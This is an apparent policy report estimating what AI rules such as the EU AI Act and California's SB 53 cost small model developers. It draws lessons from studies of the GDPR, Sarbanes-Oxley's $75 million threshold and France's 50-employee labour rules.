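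Mueller defended including quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff replied that counting these procedures would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had them. That reasoning works for a maker of medical devices, but not for a three-person software firm, which is unlikely to have a quality management system. An estimate of €400,000 is high but not absurd for a new firm's first high-risk product, and it does not apply to a developer whose product is not high-risk.

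*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites both figures as evidence that manual compliance is expensive. Newer estimates also concern high-risk products. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine that is critical of the Act, estimates that a company with 50 workers would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and then up to €150,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost of following the Act's technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for a small or medium-sized firm. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

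### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated costs for companies that train general-purpose models. It used the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the final Act, and it assumed San Francisco salaries. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and Mueller wanted looser ones, and each published an estimate that supported their position.

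| Cost | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | About €824,000 | About €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold between the two columns, but the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible, which is fair for companies that invest €60 million or more in a model. But because the cost depends so little on compute, a small firm would struggle with the same duties. At the price used earlier, $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the start-up's extra training cost about $210,000, and compliance on this scale would cost roughly four times as much.

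The final Act would not ask that of the start-up, even if it became a provider.

### What the Commission knew by late 2025

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it conceded there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act was costing businesses, because most of the rules did not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an older estimate of about €10,000 for a high-risk provider, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. That is well below Renda and colleagues' €29,277, mostly because it assumes the provider already follows standard business procedures.

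The Commission also surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 replies, about a quarter of them from firms with fewer than ten employees. Just over half had spent extra on the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, because they were unsure what it required. 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. These firms were reporting money they had spent, but such a small sample of volunteers is weak evidence about the typical small developer.

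In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, the most common difficulty with the Act was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, named by 30%. Only 12% named a lack of resources. Many of these firms seem to have found it harder to work out what the law required than to pay for compliance.

Eunews reported that extending simpler paperwork to somewhat larger companies would save at least €225 million a year. Calculating the saving per firm would require knowing how many firms would use the simpler paperwork.

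### What it costs to test a fine-tuned model

Testing is one of the few costs researchers have measured. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so a developer who repeats it with the same settings gets a slightly different model each time, and sometimes a useless one. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes that developers publish a "recipe card" stating how often a training setup fails.

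In one study, researchers trained models to detect false answers, using 36 setups and running each one 59 times. They counted a run as a failure if the model's accuracy was below 70%. One setup averaged 88% accuracy but failed in 12 of its 59 runs. A model card that reported one good run would leave out those failures. None of the 300 fine-tuned models the researchers surveyed on Hugging Face had a card that gave a failure rate.

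A developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure to be 90% confident that a setup fails no more than 10% of the time. If it failed 10% of the time, the chance of 22 successes in a row would be 0.9^22, or just under 10%.

| What the developer wants to show | Fewest runs | Chip time, BERT-base (110 million parameters) | Chip time, Qwen3-14B (15 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% fail, with 90% confidence | 22 | 2.6 minutes | 58 minutes |
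| At most 5% fail, with 95% confidence | 59 | 6.9 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| At most 1% fail, with 99% confidence | 459 | 54 minutes | 20 hours |

These times include training and evaluation but not the staff time needed to prepare the test. They are short because each run used only a few hundred examples. Every test repeats the training run, so the cost grows with the size of that run. At the earlier compute price, the hobbyist's fine-tuning costs at most $42, so 22 runs would cost at most about $920. For the start-up, 22 runs would cost $4.6 million, which rules the method out.

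The results also do not carry over to new data. One setup never failed on the original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues retrained it on dialogues. A firm that fine-tunes a model for each customer would have to repeat the test each time.

No law explicitly requires this test, and it does not check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. But it could support the accuracy figure that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

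### How often developers on Hugging Face mention the Act

If the Act were imposing much work on small developers, some of it might be visible where they publish their models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for signs of this work in all the public models, datasets and applications they could collect from Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. This gave them 4.2 million description cards, about a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages, the short notes developers write when they change a file.

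Researchers searched for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", the abbreviation "AIA" and the law's official number. Two people then read every match independently, agreed on 96% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion. They discarded more than half of the matches, many of them because "aia" is also the language code for Arosi.

| Where | Genuine mentions | What they were mostly about |
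|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1,394 (0.033%) | About 1,130 said that the project complied or who was responsible for compliance |
| Discussions | 41 | 16 concerned compliance or responsibility, and 15 alleged a violation |
| Commits | 132 | 63 concerned compliance or responsibility, and 69 concerned tools or information about the Act |

About one model card in 2,000 mentioned the Act. Most of the statements were a sentence or a paragraph long and did not explain how the developer had complied. In nine cards, developers wrote that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these developers treated the Commission's 10^23 FLOP guideline as if it were in the Act. One user made ten of the 15 allegations of violations, and others had reported that user for spam in three of the discussions.

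The study counted records, and one person can write many, so it does not show how many developers discussed the law or adapted to it. The 63 commits are its closest measure of adaptation, but several may come from the same developer. The study also misses anyone who complied without naming the Act, wrote in another language, or worked in a private or restricted repository.

The low count could reflect widespread exemption as easily as widespread neglect, because many uploaders, like the hobbyist and the start-up, may have nothing to document. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' view that the lack of documentation calls for immediate action. But the low count does make it unlikely that the Act has led many small developers to publish documentation for their models.

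### Uncertainty, contract terms and withdrawn models

Some compliance costs are not recorded as such. The start-up may need a lawyer to confirm that it has no duties, particularly if the original developer has not published the model's training compute. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, notes that firms dealing with high-risk systems have more trouble getting the information they need when they work with open-source models. A firm that can't get this information has to run its own tests, choose another model, or accept the risk.

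Labs can also pass their own costs on to customers. Renda and colleagues assumed that suppliers would do so until developers, business users and the public bore equal shares. The price increase for any one customer should be small. Even The Future Society's figure of €1.41 million would add €141 per customer if a lab spread it over 10,000 customers.

Liability could be much more expensive. Some of the model cards that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read assign responsibility for compliance to whoever uses the model. A sentence on a card probably cannot remove a duty that the Act places on the provider, but a small firm may have to pay a lawyer to be sure. A signed contract has more force. In a hypothetical case, a start-up agrees to cover a lab's legal claims and faces a 1% chance each year of a €1 million claim. Its expected cost is €10,000 a year, but it could not survive the claim itself.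 The real cost is hard to measure because labs negotiate many of their contracts privately.

A lab may also withdraw a model. The Hugging Face study quotes a notice retiring two image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements and partly to tidy up the product range. Developers who had built on these models and wanted continued support would have had to switch to another model, even if they had no legal duties of their own.

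### How openness rules could change what labs release

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study how a lab might respond to an exemption for open models. A regulator first sets a threshold for what counts as open and a penalty (the extra regulatory cost) for models that fall short. The lab (the "generalist") and a firm that fine-tunes its model (the "specialist") agree how to divide revenue. The lab then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (no release) to 1 (completely open), and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

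Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but leaves it to pay for running the model. Its best choice is to improve performance by

½ × w × [1 − s(1 − w) − hw]

Here w is openness, s is the lab's share of the revenue when the model is closed, and h is the cost of running the model. If revenue is split equally and the running cost is 0.01, the improvement is about 0.03 at an openness of 0.1 and 0.19 at 0.5, so the specialist has much more reason to invest when the lab releases more.

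The lab weighs the penalty against the cost of opening up. It is indifferent when

penalty = threshold × [A + (s − r − h) × B]

A is the model's performance before fine-tuning, B is its performance afterwards, and r is the benefit to the lab's reputation from being open. A higher threshold or a better model makes openness more expensive for the lab, so a larger penalty is needed to change its decision. The table shows three invented cases with A = 1, an equal split, r = 0.1 and h = 0.01.

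| Penalty | Threshold | Lab's payoff if closed | Lab's payoff if it meets the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | The lab opens the model |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | The lab stays closed and pays |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.15 | The lab releases nothing |

A stricter definition of openness can therefore lead to less openness. In Qiu and colleagues' full model, the lab and the specialist also renegotiate their shares when the rules change, and there are three main outcomes. If the lab's original model is weak, a moderate rule can leave both better off. If it is strong, the rule can at best move value from the lab to the specialist. If the openness threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the lab keeps its model closed and both lose.

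These predictions rest on assumptions. Qiu and colleagues compare them with real releases and find that better models tend to be more closed, but that pattern does not test how labs respond to regulation. Their theoretical model includes only one lab and one specialist, and it leaves out safety. In the EU, the penalty for staying closed may be too small to matter much. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management cost 0.59% of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model, and models above 10^25 FLOP get no exemption for being open.

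Xu and colleagues add that a lab can respond through its prices. In their economic model, a lab may charge little at first so that customers gain experience with its AI model and stay. If the law required full openness, customers could switch to a rival more easily, so the lab might stop trying to keep them and raise its fee. Fine-tuning could then decrease even though the AI model had become easier to adapt. This problem can disappear if customers' experience is just as useful with a rival's model. A subsidy for customers can also backfire, because in some conditions the lab raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

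### What the hobbyist, the start-up and the travel company would pay

Nobody has published the compliance costs of a developer like any of the three, so every amount below is an estimate. The estimate for legal advice is based on 20 hours at €300 an hour. The estimate for the start-up's paperwork uses the 124 hours that Renda and colleagues allowed for training data and record-keeping, at €32 to €100 an hour.

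| Case | Situation | Probable direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, the hobbyist | Shares the weights for free | Nothing beyond a few hours of reading |
| A, the hobbyist | Sells the model as a hiring tool in the EU | About €29,000 a year, plus €193,000 to €330,000 to set up quality management |
| B, the start-up | Can show that it is below the EU's one-third threshold | Up to €6,000 for legal advice |
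| B, the start-up | Becomes a provider because it cannot estimate the original compute | About €10,000 to €18,000 |
| C, the travel company | SB 53 does not count the original lab's compute | About €6,000 for legal advice |
| C, the travel company | SB 53 does count it | Perhaps €1 million in the first year |

The hiring tool's costs may be lower in practice, because the Omnibus lets small firms simplify their documents and quality management. Even so, few hobbyists would go ahead with such a tool. In the worst case, compliance would cost the start-up 5% to 10% of what it spent on training, which is unwelcome but affordable. Neither figure includes the cost of marking a chatbot's output as artificial, for which there is no good estimate.

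The €1 million for the travel company is the least certain figure. It is the sum of The Future Society's estimates for internal tests and documents at 10^26 FLOP, which were made for a different law. It would be about 0.2% of the company's revenue but many times the cost of fine-tuning a booking assistant. Switching to a model below the threshold would probably be much cheaper.

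## What privacy law did to small firms and market concentration

Most estimates of what AI rules cost are forecasts. The broad digital rule with the best-measured effects is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Economists have studied its effects on websites, apps and users of cloud computing. They found that small suppliers to websites lost market share to Google and Facebook within days, but most of that shift had reversed by the end of 2018.

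The GDPR governs personal data, including names, addresses and the identifiers websites use to recognise visitors. A firm needs a legal basis, often the person's consent, to collect or use this data. It must also protect the data, keep records, report breaches and respond to deletion requests. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says the law affects more than 20 million firms and has no minimum size threshold. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Maximum fines under earlier national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

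### Which suppliers websites kept

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or supply video. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France.

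A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The average number of advertising vendors fell by 24%. Three quarters of the overall drop came within days of the deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely.

To find out whether small vendors lost more than large ones, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration:

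HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one vendor's percentage share of all links between websites and vendors. Ten equal vendors would give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. It would have stayed the same if every vendor had lost the same proportion of its customers.

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

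The 17% increase in the concentration index starts from a very low base, compared with the 2,500 above which US regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated. The index is low partly because it treats each of Google's services as a separate vendor and puts vendors that do not compete, such as video hosts and advertising exchanges, in one market. Among vendors that measure a site's audience, the index rose by 239 points to 4,355, and US regulators scrutinised mergers that added as little as 100 points. Google and Facebook ended up with a larger share of a smaller market, but they did not gain customers. The proportion of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

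By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall concentration had returned to roughly their levels before the GDPR. In advertising, sites still used about 6% fewer vendors, and concentration was still about 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, so they could not tell how vendor use would have changed without it. For that reason, they trust their first-week figures more than their later ones.

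### A wider sample and a smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after, which let them separate a sudden change from existing trends. EU firms' websites with EU audiences immediately contacted 7.6% fewer third-party domains. Non-EU websites with non-EU audiences contacted 2.2% fewer, although the law did not apply to them. This spillover helps explain why researchers have trouble finding a comparison group.

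Peukert and colleagues found a much smaller rise in concentration than Johnson and colleagues did, at 1.7%. The two studies are easiest to compare on Google's combined share across all its services, which rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week in Johnson and colleagues' data but only about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7% in Peukert and colleagues' data. Google gained share in advertising and visitor statistics but lost some in video and content delivery. Peukert and colleagues' estimate may be smaller partly because they relied mainly on scans from California, and some websites treat American visitors differently from European ones.

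The studies also differ on which websites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues found that more popular sites dropped more vendors, while Peukert and colleagues found that most of the change came from sites outside the world's top 1,000. Both can be true because popular sites start with more vendors, so they can drop more of them and still change by a smaller percentage. The percentage is probably the better guide to the pressure on small sites, but dropping a vendor does not prove that a site suffered, since it may not have needed that vendor.

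### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps from the store and cut new app launches by 47%.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, dispute this explanation for the departures in *Response*. They point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. In the quarters after it applied, Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps, continuing an earlier decline.

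Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the departures. Over the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. They attribute the similarity to the law's worldwide reach, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

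The departures mattered little to most users, because the apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market. The fall in new apps could matter more, and the evidence for it is stronger. New arrivals also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a purge by Google could not have caused. The decline began before May 2018, which is consistent with developers planning ahead, although something else may have contributed.

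Some of the missing apps would probably have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated the long-term loss to users at 32% of consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, using a model of how readily people replace one app with another. They attributed the entire fall in new apps to the GDPR, so the estimate is too high if other causes contributed.

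### Less data, but a small rise in total costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison group of the four studies. It uses a large cloud-computing company's records on tens of thousands of customers from 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms with similar US firms in the same industries, before and after the GDPR. It excludes multinationals. The comparison removes the effect of any change that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide fall in prices.

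Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms in a study by Demirer and colleagues stored 26% less data than the US firms and used 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing, 0.2% in services and 0.6% in software.

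These figures cover only costs that vary with production, so they leave out fixed costs such as a legal review. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones, but these averages are a poor guide to a very small firm's costs. The study also does not measure profits, but Frey and Presidente have used that kind of financial data to study the GDPR's effects.

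### Why large suppliers gained

Economists had predicted that a consent requirement would favour large companies. Most internet users already use Google, so the company can ask once for permission that covers many services. A website that must list its vendors when it asks for consent might also prefer names that visitors recognise. Johnson and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing sites with a consent or cookie-notice tool with sites without one. The concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups.

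Consent therefore seems to explain little of what happened in 2018. The test might give a different result under strict enforcement, because many websites at the time contacted vendors before visitors consented. Peukert and colleagues suggest that Google benefited because it could get consent more easily, but they did not test this.

Websites' choices of vendor explain more of the rise in concentration. A site can share legal responsibility for what a vendor does with its visitors' data, so an owner who cannot inspect a vendor's practices has a reason to keep one with a large legal department. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to handle personal data and by only 6% among the rest, which suggests that legal risk mattered. They also found that few vendors had left the market, so departures could not explain the rise.

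The data do not show why websites preferred large vendors. The sites may have trusted Google to comply with the law, or its advertising platform may have earned them more money. If it was the money, they would have kept the platform whatever their reason for using fewer vendors.

The evidence on fixed costs is also indirect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019, and 85% said administrative work was a challenge in complying with the GDPR. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Average use per new app rose by about 60% after the GDPR. Developers may have needed more users to cover their fixed costs, but they may also have needed more because the law made targeted advertising harder and reduced what they earned per user.

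### Weak enforcement and uncounted benefits

Regulators imposed no major fines for websites' tracking practices until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites may have gone back to using more vendors because they saw that nobody was being punished. Johnson and colleagues support this view with their finding that vendor use fell and concentration rose around two later events, an industry body's revision of its consent system in autumn 2020 and the French regulator's enforcement deadline in spring 2021. The fading effect in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that the effect of a strictly enforced law would also fade.

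None of the four studies puts a value on privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Some of what they count as lost business activity is also a gain in privacy, since a website that uses fewer vendors usually shares its visitors' data with fewer companies. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission also fell, from about 50% before the GDPR to 44% afterwards, though part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

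Privacy gains can look like business losses, because a website's recorded traffic falls when fewer visitors allow tracking, even if just as many people visit. Goldberg, who wrote the study with Johnson and Shriver, separates real changes in a website's business from changes in what it records.

### Which AI rules resemble the GDPR

The GDPR applies directly to small firms, while frontier AI laws exempt nearly all of them. Google, which gained market share under the GDPR, is the kind of company the AI laws are meant to cover. The GDPR studies therefore give little reason to think that the direct costs of the AI laws will push small developers out of the market.

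Rules based on use are a closer match to the GDPR. A hobbyist who sells a fine-tuned model as a hiring tool in the EU will have most of the same duties as a large software company that sells one. Peukert and colleagues noted that the draft AI Act, like the GDPR, reached beyond the EU and set large fines based on worldwide turnover.

| AI rule | Does it cover small firms? | Main difference from the GDPR |
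|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, with simpler paperwork | Only certain uses, such as hiring |
| EU and South Korean transparency rules | Yes | Mostly notices and labels |
| China's filing and registration | Yes, for many public services | Official review before launch |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Only if they train a model or modify one heavily | Coverage depends largely on compute |
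| US state frontier laws | Almost never | Very high compute threshold, plus a revenue test for the heaviest duties |

The GDPR also applies to AI developers. If the start-up's 500 billion tokens include personal data about people in the EU, the start-up may have duties under the GDPR even though its training falls far below the AI Act's one-third threshold.

An exemption does not protect a small developer from customers who prefer large suppliers. For example, a company building a hiring tool for the EU market might have to choose between a lab's model and a start-up's. The company will be responsible for the finished tool, so it will want test results and documentation for the model inside it. The lab can probably provide these more easily, so the start-up could lose the sale even if it has no duties as a model provider. The same incentive may have led websites to keep Google, although nobody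 has yet measured it in the market for AI models.

The incentive to move to large labs should be weaker under the US frontier laws, which do not make a lab's customers responsible for the lab's failures. Switching is also harder for a company whose product depends on a single model, because it has to find a replacement and test the product again, while a website with 14 vendors can simply drop one. Any shift towards large labs would probably be slower than the shift among website vendors, and might appear mainly in new products.

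The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so researchers can still prepare a better study than was possible for the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR's deadline. If researchers started now to record regularly which models companies build on, both inside and outside the EU, it would be much easier to tell whether the rules favour large labs.

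## What size exemptions did in finance and labour law

Unlike the GDPR, most frontier AI laws exempt small developers by applying only above a fixed threshold. Two older laws also use thresholds. In the United States, an expensive audit rule applies once outsiders hold $75 million of a company's shares. In France, a set of labour duties starts at 50 employees. Both exemptions spared small firms a real cost, but also gave firms near the threshold a reason to stay small or under-report their size.

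### The $75 million line in US securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and false accounts. An outside auditor must also check the controls. From 2003, regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

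Iliev, in *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010), used the size threshold as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below it are much alike, so a sudden difference in their audit fees is probably due to the law. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports his main result, that compliance in 2004 raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company in his sample. The average company had a market value of about $135 million. Iliev also found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

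The $528,000 is a first-year figure and probably overstates the long-run cost. Auditors and companies were still learning what the rule required, and regulators relaxed it in 2007. By 2012, surveyed companies worth less than $10 billion reported an average cost of $350,000 for the auditor's check.

Some companies avoided the cost by staying below the $75 million threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the Act. Afterwards, exempt companies were about 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison would predict to be below the threshold a year later. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These effects were weaker among companies further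 below the threshold.

Regulators measured the float on only one day a year, the last trading day of the second fiscal quarter. Gao and colleagues found that exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter, which would push their share price down just before the measurement. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You) also found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in that quarter.

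Crossing the threshold was also hard to reverse. Until December 2005, a company whose float had passed $75 million could escape the stricter rules only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years. A manager who expected a good year followed by a bad one therefore had a strong reason to keep the float under $75 million.

The evidence on investment is mixed. Coates and Srinivasan cite a later study by Albuquerque and Zhu, which found that investment fell by similar amounts at companies above and below the size threshold and had begun falling before the Act. The timing of bad news is harder to explain without the exemption, but it does the economy much less harm than cancelled investment would. Gao and colleagues also could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny. The Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' group,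 surveyed 1,001 investors in 2010 and found that 65% were concerned about the permanent exemption.

### The 50th employee in France

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. It must also report its employment contracts to the government every month, and large layoffs become more expensive. According to an employers' lobby quoted in HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*, France had 1,600 companies with 49 employees in 2012 and only 600 with 50.

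In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used tax records to estimate what these duties cost. In most countries, the number of firms falls in a regular pattern as size increases. In France, it drops at 50 employees and then resumes the same pattern at a lower level. A one-off cost would produce a cluster at 49 employees and a gap just above it, but would not reduce the number of much larger firms. Garicano and colleagues therefore inferred that the duties act mainly like a tax on every employee.

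In their model, a tax at rate t multiplies the number of firms well above the line by

(1 + t)^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here β describes how quickly firms become rarer with size, and θ how quickly output grows as a firm adds staff. With β at about 1.8 and θ at about 0.8, the exponent is −4. The estimated tax of 2.3% gives 1.023^−4 ≈ 0.91, or about 9% fewer large firms than the pattern among smaller ones predicts. The tax estimate depends heavily on θ, and other plausible values of θ give estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

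In the model, a firm that would ideally have 52 employees does better to stop at 49, and crossing the threshold is worthwhile only for firms that can grow to about 59. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size, which fits the idea that some of them would otherwise have grown.

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, assuming that French wages can fall only enough to partly offset the duties. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers bear most of the loss, through lower pay and about 140,000 fewer jobs, and large firms lose as well. Small firms gain because the duties reduce larger firms' demand for staff, which makes labour cheaper even for employers that have no duties.

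Very little of this loss comes from workers being in the wrong firms. With flexible wages, that part is worth only 0.02% of GDP, and almost all the rest is the cost of complying. Garicano and colleagues count that cost as waste because they found no sign that employees accept lower pay in return for the protections. They concede that the rules may have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents.

Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, reached a far smaller estimate from the same cluster. They modelled the duties as a one-off cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%, and found that abolishing them would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues object that firms which had passed 50 employees in the previous five years still clustered at 49, even though they would already have paid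 the cost if it were mostly one-off.

### Real size and reported size

Both French estimates rely mainly on the headcount that firms reported on their tax returns. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcount from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees...*, the cluster at 49 disappeared. Payroll records are much harder to falsify because each employee appears separately and errors can bring heavy fines.

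The mismatch between reported and real headcounts looks deliberate. The share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% when the real number reached 50. Firms with 51 employees tended to leave out two, firms with 52 left out three, and so on, which kept the reported number at 49. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, but the reported headcount was often the only public figure a union could use to decide which firms needed a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when real size did.

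Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that did not. The size threshold therefore seems to have let many firms avoid their duties for a while without slowing their growth much.

Garicano and colleagues had considered whether firms were underreporting their headcount, but doubted that this explained their results. They reasoned that France had 2,190 inspectors and that firms just below the line seemed to have made real changes, such as about 3.6% more working hours per employee. But dividing true hours by a false headcount would produce the same increase. Their stronger evidence is that payroll data gave similar estimates. In those data, the number of larger firms still drops, even though the cluster of firms just below the line is faint or absent. Together, the studies are good evidence that firms want to stay below the line,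 but the estimate that the line costs France 3.4% of GDP is weakly supported.

### Why mid-sized firms can pay the largest share

Exemptions also affect which firms pay the most relative to their size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated the share of firms' wage bills spent on complying with regulation from 2002 to 2014. The researchers rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces. On their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

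The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, firms with around 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions that firms lose as they grow. Beyond 500 employees, fixed costs matter more, because a large firm can give compliance work to a few specialists and spread their salaries over a bigger business. The researchers found no evidence that differences in enforcement play a sizeable part.

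Their measure leaves out fees to outside lawyers and accountants, as well as the cost of learning the rules for the first time, which is highest for a new firm. In surveys they cite, outside advisers account for only 3% to 9% of compliance spending in finance and manufacturing, but a three-person firm is likely to depend on them more. The burden on the smallest firms may therefore be higher than measured.

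SB 53 could produce the same pattern among AI developers. Suppose the duties of a large frontier developer cost $1 million a year. A company with $400 million in revenue would avoid almost all of that cost. One with $600 million would pay 0.17% of its revenue, and a lab with $20 billion would pay 0.005%. Among companies that train frontier models, a mid-sized challenger would be at the greatest disadvantage against the biggest labs.

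### When staying below a line is worth it

A firm gains by staying below a threshold only if the added cost of complying with the rules above it exceeds the profit from growing past it. Most small AI developers are too far below the thresholds to face that choice. The start-up in the earlier example could do about ten times as much extra training before reaching the EU's one-third threshold.

The EU's much lower fallback threshold, which applies when the original model's compute is unknown, would probably not make the start-up limit its training either. To stay below it, the start-up would have to cut its training data from 500 billion tokens to about 79 billion, whereas becoming a provider would cost perhaps €10,000 to €18,000. If the extra data is worth the roughly $210,000 cost of training, the start-up should train as planned and write the documents.

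California's $500 million revenue threshold should cause little distortion for a similar reason. A company that earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales would recover a $1 million compliance cost from $5 million of extra revenue, so only companies within about 1% of the threshold would gain by staying below it. In the French model, the equivalent range was about 20%. Revenue is also harder to hold down than a share price on a single day, because California's test covers a full year and includes affiliates. A costlier duty, such as the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would widen the range.

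### Compute is easier to adjust than headcount

A developer chooses a model's training compute in advance and can stop a run slightly early without dismissing anyone or turning away customers. The test-loss formula that Pistillo and Villalobos used gives a rough idea of what a developer would give up by stopping at a threshold of 10^26.

| Planned compute | Compute given up | Increase in test loss |
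|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 67% | 18% |
| 10^27 | 90% | 41% |

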